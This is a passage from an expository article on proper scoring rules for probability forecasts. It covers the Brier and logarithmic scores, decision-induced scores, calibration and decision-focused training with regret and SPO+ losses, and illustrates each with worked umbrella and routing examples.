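# Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to: when this rewards misreporting and how honesty can be restored

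## How a scoring rule makes an honest forecast the best report

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number, which may serve as a grade, a payment or a training signal. Meteorologists developed scoring rules to judge weather forecasts, and economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers now use them too. Under a well-chosen rule, a forecaster who wants the highest average score can do no better than to report the probability it actually holds. This result depends on easily overlooked conditions, some of which can fail once somebody acts on the forecast.

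A forecaster, which may be a person, a trader in a market or a trained model, reports a probability to a principal, who pays the score. Suppose the forecast is for a single yes-or-no event, rain tomorrow. The forecaster's belief, p, is the probability it privately gives to rain, and its report, r, is the probability it states. The two can differ, and the principal sees only the report. The next day both parties see whether it rained, and the outcome y is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not.

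Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters could take to "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. Some natural-looking rules encourage this. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r of rain, and the principal pays r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r dollars, which is 58 cents for reporting honestly and 70 cents for claiming that rain is certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in the version of this rule for continuous quantities.

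Brier's remedy was to square the gap between forecast and outcome. With the sign turned so that higher is better, the Brier score for one yes-or-no event is −(r − y)². (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for both outcomes and counted low totals as good, so the figures in the 1950 paper run from 0 to 2.) The forecaster cannot know its score in advance, but it can work out its expected score, the average over both outcomes weighted by its own belief. For a belief of 0.7:

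| Report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score | Loss against honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

The last column is the squared distance between the report and 0.7, and a line of algebra shows that this holds for every report and every belief:

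−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right contains the report, and it is largest, at zero, when r equals p.

Brier's worked example of ten actual rain forecasts uses the same arithmetic, with frequencies in place of beliefs. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's scale. Someone with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The difference between those two scores, 0.02, is the square of the 0.1 gap between 0.2 and the observed frequency, doubled because Brier counted both outcomes.

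A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat payment of $5 is proper, even though it gives the forecaster no incentive to be honest. The zero-one score, which pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise, is also proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 0.7 chance of occurring has an expected score of 0.7 for any report above 0.5, so reporting 0.99 does as well as reporting 0.7. Scores that depend only on which action a forecast recommends tend to have ties of this kind. Ruberry (2013), in the doctoral thesis *Prediction Markets*, argues that methods that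 are not strictly proper need serious justification.

Strictly proper rules can also be used to fit statistical models. Gneiting and Raftery describe choosing the parameters that maximize a model's average score over the observed data. As the amount of data grows, the chosen parameters approach the true ones, if the model can represent the truth.

### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The Brier score belongs to a large family of scoring rules, and a graph shows what they have in common. Let S(r, y) be the score of report r when the outcome is y. Reporting r is like holding a bet worth S(r, 1) if it rains and S(r, 0) if it does not. The expected value of that bet, plotted against the forecaster's belief p, is a straight line from S(r, 0) at p = 0 to S(r, 1) at p = 1. Under the Brier score, the line for a report of 0.7 rises from −0.49 to −0.09.

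Each possible report supplies one such line, and a forecaster with belief p wants the report whose line is highest at p. The highest values available at each belief form a curve, G, which is the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is convex. The rule is proper exactly when the line for each report r meets G at p = r.

The construction also works backwards. Draw any convex curve G over the beliefs from 0 to 1, and let a report of r stand for the line that touches the curve at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents. At belief p, then, the tangent drawn at p reaches the curve, while a tangent drawn anywhere else passes at or below it. The two ends of the tangent are the payments:

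S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. (At a corner, any slope that keeps the line under the curve works.) If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at a single point and the rule is strictly proper. Along a straight stretch, many reports share one line, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one of them to another. The curve for the zero-one score is a V made of two straight stretches that meet at 0.5. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, briefly give this argument in both directions for any finite number of outcomes, with planes in place of lines.

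For the Brier score, G(p) is −p(1 − p), and the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at r is the squared distance found earlier. Other curves give different penalties for misreporting. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a forecaster's belief is 0.7, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected logarithmic score by about 0.15 and reporting 0.5 lowers it by about 0.08, while either report lowers the expected Brier score by 0.04. A forecaster who reports certainty without being certain risks a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

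*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the first general version of the theorem, for finitely many outcomes, to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy. Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, says that McCarthy stated the result without proof and that A. D. Hendrickson and R. J. Buehler gave a full proof in 1971. That same year, the statistician Leonard Savage published a related representation, which Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous and extended to general outcomes. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that someone named Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper affecting the case of just two possible weather outcomes, and admitted he had never understood exactly what was at issue. The later proofs cover that case.

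### The reward for predictability

The height of the curve G at p is also the best expected score that a forecaster with belief p can attain. Under the Brier score, this best score is much higher for predictable events. An honest forecaster expects −0.25 on a fair coin, −0.21 on an event it believes 70 per cent likely, −0.09 at 90 per cent, and 0 on a certainty. If the true chance of a dry day is 0.99, even a careless forecaster who says 0.8 has an expected score of about −0.05, far above the −0.25 of a perfect forecaster of coin tosses.

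So average scores on different sets of events are a poor guide to who forecasts better, and Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing them without care. Border gives the example of the television weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who looks skilful because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect. Meteorologists have tried to correct for this with skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, such as the local historical frequency, and rescale the result. But according to Gneiting and Raftery, skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. With the Brier skill score, though, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

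The same bend in the curve gives the forecaster a reason to gather information. Suppose it believes the probability is 0.7, and one more measurement would move that belief to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance. Its expected score is −0.21 without the measurement and −0.17 with it, the average of −0.25 and −0.09, so the measurement is worth 0.04 to the forecaster before costs. Wang and Yu show that under a proper rule, information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score. This was close to McCarthy's original concern. The 1981 letter describes a principal who wants a weatherman to report honestly and also to run the experiments the principal would have run in his place. McCarthy's solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the business, along with a fair side bet on the weather.

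While the event is fixed, the reward for predictability does not weaken the incentive to report honestly. The term −p(1 − p) does not contain the report, and today's report cannot make tomorrow's rain easier to predict. But suppose a forecaster could get the principal to score it on an event with a 90 per cent chance instead of a coin toss. With honest reports, the switch would raise its expected score by 0.16. If the forecaster had to report 0.6 on the likelier event to bring about the switch, the misreport would lower its expected score by only 0.09, leaving a net gain of 0.07. A strictly proper rule does not prevent this, because it guarantees that honesty is the best report only when the report does not affect which event is scored.

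A market scoring rule, a mechanism due to the economist Robin Hanson, removes predictability from a trader's expected profit. The market opens with an initial public forecast that traders revise one after another. When the outcome is known, the principal pays each trader the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. The trader cannot change the earlier score, so subtracting it leaves their best report unchanged. A trader who believes 0.7 and finds the market at 0.5 gains 0.16 from moving it to 0.7 if it rains and loses 0.24 if it does not, an expected profit of 0.04. This is again the squared distance, now between the old forecast and the trader's belief. The term for predictability has cancelled, so traders expect a profit only when they see an error to correct. However many people trade, the principal pays in total only the last forecast's score minus the initial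 forecast's. Chen and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only one forecast at a time. A trader who can return may profit by misleading the others first and correcting them afterwards. Decision markets, which collect a forecast for each action the principal might take, build on the same payment.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its expected score. People often do not behave this way. Suppose someone with no other money is paid one dollar plus the Brier score, and values money logarithmically. If their belief is 0.7, their best report is about 0.62, which brings the two possible payments closer together. If the principal knows the forecaster's attitude to risk, it can adjust the payments to compensate, but it usually has to estimate that attitude. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen,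 Fountain and colleagues (2010) describe a large gap between theoretical and empirical work on eliciting beliefs, and note that the theory relies on strong auxiliary assumptions.

Contests also break this assumption. Krause and co-authors (2021) observe that proper rules encourage truthful reports when every forecaster receives its own score, but that a single prize for the best score favours more extreme reports. For example, if two forecasters both believe the chance of rain is 70 per cent and report it honestly, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 75 per cent instead, that forecaster wins whenever it rains, which both believe has a 70 per cent chance of happening.

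The principal must also be able to observe the outcome, or something related to it in a known way. Wang and Yu mention a programme that asked forecasters whether the findings of some 3,000 studies would replicate, although only a small fraction of the studies would ever be retested. For such cases, researchers have devised methods that score a forecast against other people's reports, but these methods need further assumptions about how those reports relate to the truth.

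A further assumption is that the forecaster has no stake beyond the score. An outside stake matters only when the report can affect something else the forecaster cares about. Someone who has bet heavily on rain still does best by reporting honestly if the report affects only the score, because the bet pays the same whatever they report.

McCarthy's 1956 paper also stated the condition that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event, which most later work leaves unstated. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* because they study what happens when it fails. The derivation relies on this condition when it treats p as the same number for every report. If p changes with r, the term −p(1 − p) changes too, and the forecaster may score better by making the event predictable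 than by reporting its probability correctly.

The condition holds automatically for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but it may not hold for a forecast that somebody will use to make a decision. The decision can undermine the guarantee in three ways. First, it can determine which forecasts are tested. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company asks how profitable solar and wind projects would be and then invests in only one, so the forecast for the other can never be checked. Second, the decision can change the outcome, as when a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads officials to impose distancing rules that keep infections down. Third, the forecaster may gain directly from the decision. An adviser who owns shares in a turbine maker has a reason to exaggerate the prospects for wind, and only a large enough reward for accuracy will outweigh it.

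## Scores computed from a decision that does not affect the outcome

A score computed from a decision need not reward false reports if the decision does not affect the outcome and the outcome is observed whichever action is taken. Many decisions meet these conditions. Someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella, for example, does not change the weather, and learns whether it rained either way. If the principal takes the action that looks best under the report, and pays the forecaster according to how well that action turns out, no false report can beat an honest one in expectation. Many false reports can match it, however, which causes problems when anyone else uses the forecast.

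Suppose the principal is a commuter who loses 1 unit of utility if she carries an umbrella and 3 if she gets wet. If the reported probability of rain is r, she expects to lose 3r without the umbrella and 1 with it, so she carries it when r is above 1/3. The forecaster receives a decision-induced score equal to the commuter's utility, which is −1 if she carried the umbrella. If she left it at home, the score is −3 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry.

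### The proof that honesty is optimal

Write u(a, y) for the principal's utility from action a when the outcome is y, and u(a; p) for the average of that utility when the probability of rain is p. Let a(r) be the action with the highest average utility under the report r. The score for reporting r is then u(a(r), y), and a forecaster with belief p expects

u(a(r); p) ≤ u(a(p); p)

The right-hand side is the expected score of an honest report. The inequality holds because a(p) is, by definition, the best action for someone with belief p, while a(r) is just one of the available actions. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives essentially this proof for outcomes of any kind, and notes that virtually any decision problem produces a proper scoring rule this way. A best action must exist for every report, and the principal must break ties between best actions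 by a fixed rule.

Both sides of the inequality use the same p, so the proof relies on McCarthy's condition that neither the report nor the principal's action changes the chance of rain.

The principal must also choose her action using the same utility that she uses for the score. Suppose the commuter dislikes umbrellas and carries one only when the report is above 1/2, but still pays the forecaster as if the costs were 1 and 3. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 expects −1.2 from an honest report, because the commuter then leaves the umbrella at home, and −1 from a report of 0.51. The commuter can remove this incentive to misreport by computing the score from the action that would be best under the report at those costs, regardless of what she actually does. She can compute this score even if she makes no real decision, because she sees the weather in any case and her choice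 does not affect it.

The same construction can turn an improper rule into a proper one. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) points out that the principal can take the forecaster's reported probability and submit, on the forecaster's behalf, the report that maximizes the expected payment under the original rule, given that probability. For example, a rule that pays r dollars if it rains and 1 − r if it stays dry, where r is the reported probability of rain, rewards exaggeration. If the principal exaggerates for the forecaster, the result is the zero-one score, under which any report above 0.5 earns one dollar if it rains and nothing if it stays dry.

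### Why honesty is not required

Like the zero-one score, the umbrella score is proper but not strictly proper. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.6:

| Report | Commuter's action | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Leaves umbrella | −3 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 0.34 | Carries umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.60 | Carries umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.99 | Carries umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |

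Reports of 0.34 and 0.99 give very different chances of rain, but they lead to the same action and so to the same score. Every proper rule corresponds to a convex curve, and here each action contributes one straight line to that curve. In the umbrella problem, the curve falls from 0 to −1 as the belief rises from 0 to 1/3 and is flat after that, so all reports above 1/3 get the same score.

A misreport worsens the forecaster's expected score only if it falls on the opposite side of 1/3 from the forecaster's belief p. The score then worsens by 3|p − 1/3|, which is 0.8 for a belief of 0.6 but only 0.05 for a belief of 0.35. In effect, the commuter is asking only whether the probability is above 1/3. Wang and Yu describe a similar case, in which a traveller would rather ride than walk if the chance of snow is above 3/4. Scoring the forecaster by the traveller's choice elicits only whether the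 forecaster believes the chance is above 3/4.

With more actions, there are more thresholds. If the commuter also owns a hooded jacket that adds 0.4 to her loss when she brings it but reduces the harm from rain from 3 to 1.2, she brings nothing when her probability of rain is below about 0.22, the jacket when it is between 0.22 and 0.5, and the umbrella when it is higher. Her score now distinguishes three ranges of belief, but any two reports above 0.5 still get the same score.

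The ties disappear when every belief has its own best action. Suppose a gambler must divide all their money between a bet on rain and a bet on a dry day, each of which pays double, and values money logarithmically. If they believe the probability of rain is p, their best choice is to bet a fraction p of their money on rain. The score this decision induces is the logarithmic score plus a constant, which is strictly proper. A decision-induced score therefore fails to require honesty when the decision is so coarse that different forecasts lead to the same action.

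### Every proper rule comes from some decision

Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from some decision problem. To construct one, we take the possible reports as the actions and the score of r as the utility of reporting r. Because the rule is proper, the best action for someone with belief p is to report p, so the score this problem induces is the original rule. Foster and Hart (2026) state in *Proper Calibeating* that a scoring rule is proper if and only if some utility function induces it. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, state the version for bounded rules, which come from decision problems with bounded payoffs.

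This converse is true almost by definition, and *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) calls its own proof of it "somewhat trivial". *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives a less artificial version for rules whose curve has finitely many straight pieces. Each piece becomes one action, so a curve with three pieces describes a person choosing among three actions. The Brier score's curve has no straight pieces and would need infinitely many actions. But the Brier score can also be understood more naturally as the combined score of many people who each face a choice as simple as the commuter's.

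### Averaging over many thresholds

Meteorologists call this choice the cost-loss problem. A user can pay c for protection, or go without and lose 1 if it rains, where c lies between 0 and 1. The user buys protection when the report is above c, so c is both the relative cost of protection and the threshold. Dividing the commuter's costs by 3 gives c = 1/3.

Now imagine a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all acting on the same report r. Those with thresholds below r protect themselves and pay c each. The rest pay nothing on a dry day (y = 0) and 1 each on a rainy day (y = 1). The average loss is

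∫₀ʳ c dc + ∫ᵣ¹ y dc = r²/2 + (1 − r)y = (r − y)²/2 + y/2

The last step holds because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. For example, if the report is 0.6 and it rains, the protected users contribute 0.18 and the unprotected users contribute 0.4. The total, 0.58, is half the squared error (0.08) plus 0.5.

The term y/2 does not depend on the report. It is what the users would pay even with perfect foresight, because on a rainy day they would all buy protection, at an average cost of 1/2. Apart from this term, the average loss is half the squared error, so a forecaster scored on the average utility of all these users has exactly the incentives of the Brier score. (The factor of one half is easy to lose. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the theorem without it, although their own table of costs implies it.)

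The same picture shows why averaging removes the ties. If the belief is p, any false report r leads some users to act wrongly, namely those with thresholds between p and r. Each of them loses |p − c| in expectation, where c is the user's threshold, and these losses add up to (p − r)²/2. For the forecaster with a belief of 0.6, the expected loss is now about 0.034 for a report of 0.34 and about 0.076 for a report of 0.99, although neither report lost anything under the commuter's score.

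A principal can get this effect without a real population of users. After the forecaster reports, she can draw a threshold at random and score the forecaster on what a user with that threshold would have done. Because the forecaster does not know the threshold in advance, only the honest report gives the best score on average.

Some thresholds can count more than others. In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Mark Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these threshold scores. Flores and colleagues trace the first integral formula of this kind to a 1966 paper by Shuford and co-authors, and credit Schervish with recognizing it as an average over decision problems. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* loosely compares the result to the way a Fourier series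 builds a complicated function from simple waves.

The rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds carries some weight. Equal weights give the Brier score. Weights proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which are very large near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score. For a belief of 0.7, the logarithmic score penalizes a report of 0.9 more than a report of 0.5 because the thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 carry more weight than those between 0.5 and 0.7. The umbrella score is the extreme case in which a single threshold carries all the weight.

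Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing whose decisions matter, and weighting all thresholds equally is not always sensible. Assel and co-authors objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider. A doctor might order a biopsy at a risk of 5 or 20 per cent, but would never wait for 90. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of the Brier and logarithmic scores that average only over a plausible range. With these versions, reports on the same side of the range again earn the same score. If only thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent count, reports of 0.3 and 0.9 tie, which is harmless only if nobody with a higher threshold uses the forecast.

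For yes-or-no events, the threshold scores generate all proper scoring rules, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no family of simple rules described by a finite number of parameters can do this when there are four or more possible outcomes.

### When a forecast has more than one user

Suppose the commuter's forecaster, still with a belief of 0.6, publishes its report. Two other people read it. A painter can postpone a job at a cost of 2, or go ahead and lose 4 if it rains, so the painter's threshold is 0.5. The organizer of an outdoor concert can cancel at a cost of 8, or go ahead and lose 10 if it rains, which gives a threshold of 0.8. If the forecaster's belief is right, their expected losses are as follows:

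| User | Threshold | Report of 0.34 | Report of 0.60 | Report of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Painter | 0.50 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Organizer | 0.80 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

A report of 0.99 makes the organizer cancel a concert that was worth holding, and a report of 0.34 sends the painter out on a day when postponing was better. The forecaster's pay depends only on the commuter, so it earns the same from either false report as from the truth. It might still choose a false one for convenience or because of a small outside interest. Training a model on the commuter's losses would not penalize these false reports either.

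Something like this happened at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology in the summer of 2022–23, when meteorologists edited automated thunderstorm probabilities before publishing them. They often capped the probabilities just below 30 per cent to match a separate outlook for emergency services and others, in which 30 per cent separates "possible" from "likely". *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) plots the average loss at every threshold for both sets of next-day forecasts. The edited forecasts were worse than the automated ones for users with thresholds between 22 and 29 per cent, and as good or better for everyone else.

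Loveday and colleagues attribute both the harm and the benefit to the capping. But capping cannot fully explain them, since cutting a forecast from 40 to 29 per cent does not change what a user with a threshold of 25 per cent will do. Other edits must have contributed, and the meteorologists did also raise storm probabilities to at least 30 per cent over most of the tropics when rain was likely enough. Whether the editing improved the forecasts depends on the user. When the loss curves of two forecasts cross, as they do here, proper scoring rules disagree about which forecast is better.

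Evaluations at a single threshold are common in machine learning. Accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right, is usually the decision-induced score of a user with a threshold of one half who minds both kinds of error equally. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on such classifiers reported accuracy, while across the survey fewer than 15 per cent used the Brier score and fewer than 5 per cent the logarithmic score. Accuracy can hide large differences between forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for merging two probability estimates into one. Given estimates of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas return values from 0.55 to 0.86, which all receive the same score at a threshold of one half.

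### What calibration adds for many decision makers

Averaging over thresholds makes honesty the only best report, but a forecaster who is honestly mistaken can still score well on average and lead some users to bad decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which it rains on half of all days. A forecaster announces either certain rain or a certain dry day, and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is 0.2, better than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50 per cent every day. Suppose a user can bet on rain, winning 0.9 or losing 0.1, or on a dry day, winning 0.1 or losing 0.9. This user should bet on rain whenever its chance is above 10 per cent. Acting on the overconfident forecasts earns 0.3 a day on average, while acting on a constant 50 per cent would earn 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that no single bounded scoring rule avoids this problem.

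Calibration offers a different kind of protection. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60 per cent of the days for which it forecasts a 60 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other number it uses. The overconfident forecaster is not calibrated, because it rains on only 80 per cent of the days for which it forecasts certain rain. For any user who takes the forecasts at face value, regret is how much more they could have earned by choosing, with hindsight, the best action for each number the forecaster announced. Foster and Hart show that this regret equals the forecaster's calibration error, measured by the scoring rule that the user's decision problem induces. A forecaster is therefore calibrated in the long run exactly when every user with bounded payoffs has no such regret in the long run.

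Most forecasters are not perfectly calibrated, and the harm this does varies from user to user. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, consider a forecaster who says 40 per cent on days when it rains 20 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent on days when it rains 80 per cent of the time. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50 per cent loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50 per cent as the true frequency. But a user in the cost-loss problem with a threshold of 0.3 buys protection on the "40 per cent" days, each time paying 0.1 more than the expected loss. Hu and Wu therefore measure miscalibration by the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by replacing the forecasts with the true frequencies.

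Kleinberg and colleagues' own measure, U-calibration, also takes the worst case over users, but it is a weaker standard because it tests only whether following the forecasts is worse than acting on the overall frequency of rain. Suppose a forecaster says 25 per cent on days that always stay dry and 75 per cent on days that always turn out wet. No user does worse with these forecasts than with a constant 50 per cent, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user with a threshold of 0.2 buys protection every day, and would save money by learning that a forecast of 25 per cent always means a dry day.

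Measures that ignore decisions can be even more misleading. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01 per cent chance of rain on dry days and 49.99 per cent on rainy days, with equal numbers of each. Every forecast is within 0.01 percentage points of the calibrated forecast of 50 per cent, so some standard measures of calibration error are close to zero. Yet a user who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50 per cent will carry it on every dry day and never when it rains. Hartline and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to the forecasts, so that small errors can no longer put everyone on the wrong side of a threshold at once.

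Calibration makes forecasts safe to take at face value, but it does not make them informative. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can achieve calibration in the long run, whatever the weather, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Calibration also doesn't determine which of two forecasters is better. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whom two proper scoring rules rank in opposite orders. Because calibration is a property of a long record, a principal who wants an honest answer about a particular day still needs a strictly proper score.

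## What training on decision losses does to a model's forecasts

Decision-focused training adjusts a forecasting model to improve the decisions made from its forecasts, rather than the accuracy of the forecasts. It is now an active field in operations research, where forecasts usually feed a solver, a program that searches for the best route, schedule or portfolio. The method can improve the decisions it targets, but it can also leave the forecasts very inaccurate.

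Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) use vehicle routing as an example in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. A model predicts the travel time on every road from inputs such as the hour and the weather, and a solver finds the fastest route under those predictions. The training program then looks up the times recorded that day, including those on roads the route avoided, and computes the regret, which is the time the chosen route took minus the time of the route that was actually fastest. It repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the average regret over many days. Ordinary training would skip the solver and compare predicted with recorded times road by road.

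Write c for the list of true costs, ĉ for the forecast, and w\*(ĉ) for the decision that minimizes cost under the forecast. Then

regret = c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, so regret is a decision-induced score with the sign reversed, plus a constant. It is therefore proper but usually not strictly proper, because forecasting the true average costs minimizes expected regret, but so do many other forecasts.

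A small change in one predicted travel time usually leaves the route, and therefore the regret, unchanged. Occasionally the route switches and the regret jumps. Standard training methods adjust the model by following the slope of the loss, but here the slope is zero almost everywhere. Engineers therefore often train on a surrogate loss, a formula that stands in for regret and has a slope these methods can use.

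Training on decision losses can produce false forecasts in three ways. Regret does not penalize some errors, a simple model may have to give up accuracy to get decisions right, and a surrogate loss may have its minimum at the wrong forecast.

### Errors that leave the decision unchanged

If a model doubles every predicted travel time, the solver picks the same route and the regret is the same. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes how, in problems where costs add up as travel times do, the possible forecasts divide into cones, one for each decision. All forecasts inside a cone have the same regret. With two roads, the driver takes the first whether the forecast is 10 and 20 minutes or 1 and 200 minutes.

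A forecast of zero for every road makes all routes tie. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that if regret were calculated using the best of the tied routes, a model could reach zero regret by always predicting zero. They define regret using the worst of the tied routes instead.

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that, under some regularity conditions, the gradient of the regret is the gradient of the squared error with the decision-irrelevant part of the error removed. Training on regret therefore directly corrects only the errors that affect the decision.

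Some methods deliberately discard the scale of the costs, because the solver's decision depends only on their ratios. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, divide each recorded list of costs by its length (the square root of the sum of the squared costs), give lists with greater original length more weight, and fit the model by least squares. If two roads always take 30 and 40 minutes, the length is 50 and the model learns to predict 0.6 and 0.8, which preserves the ratio. Training does not call the solver, so it is faster by orders of magnitude, and Wan and Liu report decisions about as good as those of leading methods. But the predictions are no longer in minutes, so a dispatcher could not use them to tell a customer when to expect a delivery.

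The scale of a forecast does matter if the solver penalizes large commitments. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) studies such solvers, which use the penalty to guard against forecast errors. Suppose a firm can carry out any fraction z of a project that would save 1 if completed, and its solver maximizes the forecast saving times z, minus z². An honest forecast of 1 leads the firm to do half the project and save 0.5. A forecast of 2 leads it to do the whole project and save 1. Training on the savings achieved therefore rewards exaggerated forecasts, which offset the penalty. As with the commuter who dislikes umbrellas, the action is chosen by one rule and scored by another.

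### Models too simple to fit every case

Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of day, x = 1, 2 and 3, with chances of rain of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The model can report only w times x, where w is a single number set by training. The user is the commuter with a threshold of 1/3, who loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 3 by getting wet.

| Kind of day | True chance of rain | Best action | Least squares (w ≈ 0.229) | w = 0.15 |
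|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.1 | Leave umbrella | 0.23, leaves it | 0.15, leaves it |
| x = 2 | 0.2 | Leave umbrella | 0.46, carries it | 0.30, leaves it |
| x = 3 | 0.9 | Carry umbrella | 0.69, carries it | 0.45, carries it |

Least squares sets w to (0.1 + 0.4 + 2.7)/14, or about 0.229, and the commuter carries an umbrella needlessly when x = 2. With w = 0.15 she makes the right choice for every x, and her average loss falls from 0.77 to 0.63. But the model now reports 0.45 on the wettest days, when the true probability is 0.9, and its mean squared distance from the true probabilities rises from 0.043 to 0.072. Her average loss is the same for any w between 1/9 and 1/6, so a model trained on her regret alone could report anything from 0.33 to 0.5 on those days.

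The painter, whose threshold is one half, is worse off. Under least squares the painter acts correctly on all three kinds of day, but with w = 0.15 the painter wrongly goes out when x = 3 and expects to lose 3.6 instead of 2.

A slightly richer model does not always resolve the conflict between accuracy and good decisions. If the model can also add a constant, least squares gives forecasts of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the commuter still makes her mistake at x = 2. With a third adjustable number, the model can report all three probabilities exactly, and the conflict disappears.

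Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with two roads whose travel times are curved functions of one variable. Straight lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver often takes the slower road. Lines fitted to minimize regret lie far from the data, but they cross where the true curves do and produce no wrong decisions on the 20 training points. They call such forecasts "better" wrong predictions. In their shortest-path experiments, a linear model trained on their surrogate loss beat a random forest, a much more flexible method, when the true relationship was highly nonlinear.

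When a model is well specified, meaning it can represent the truth, training for accuracy can instead lead to lower regret than training on decision losses. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* summarizes two theoretical comparisons that show this under some further conditions, by Hu and co-authors in 2022 and Elmachtoub and co-authors in 2023. Liu's explanation is that regret discards information. A recorded travel time of 50 minutes is useful for training a model for accuracy even when the road was obviously a bad choice, but it may not affect regret at all.

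### The surrogate loss SPO+

SPO+, the surrogate that Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed, takes its name from "smart predict-then-optimize". Its formula is

SPO+ loss = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w\*(c) − c·w\*(c)

where w ranges over the available decisions. The loss is never smaller than the regret, and it is convex in the forecast, so training cannot get stuck at a false minimum of the loss itself. (With a complicated model, training can still get stuck for other reasons.)

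The slope of SPO+ depends on the difference between the best decision under the true costs, c, and the best decision under 2ĉ − c, which is the true costs reflected through the forecast ĉ. The expected loss is lowest when the two decisions are equal on average. This condition holds if the forecast equals the true mean and the costs are distributed symmetrically around it, because the reflected costs then have the same distribution as the true costs.

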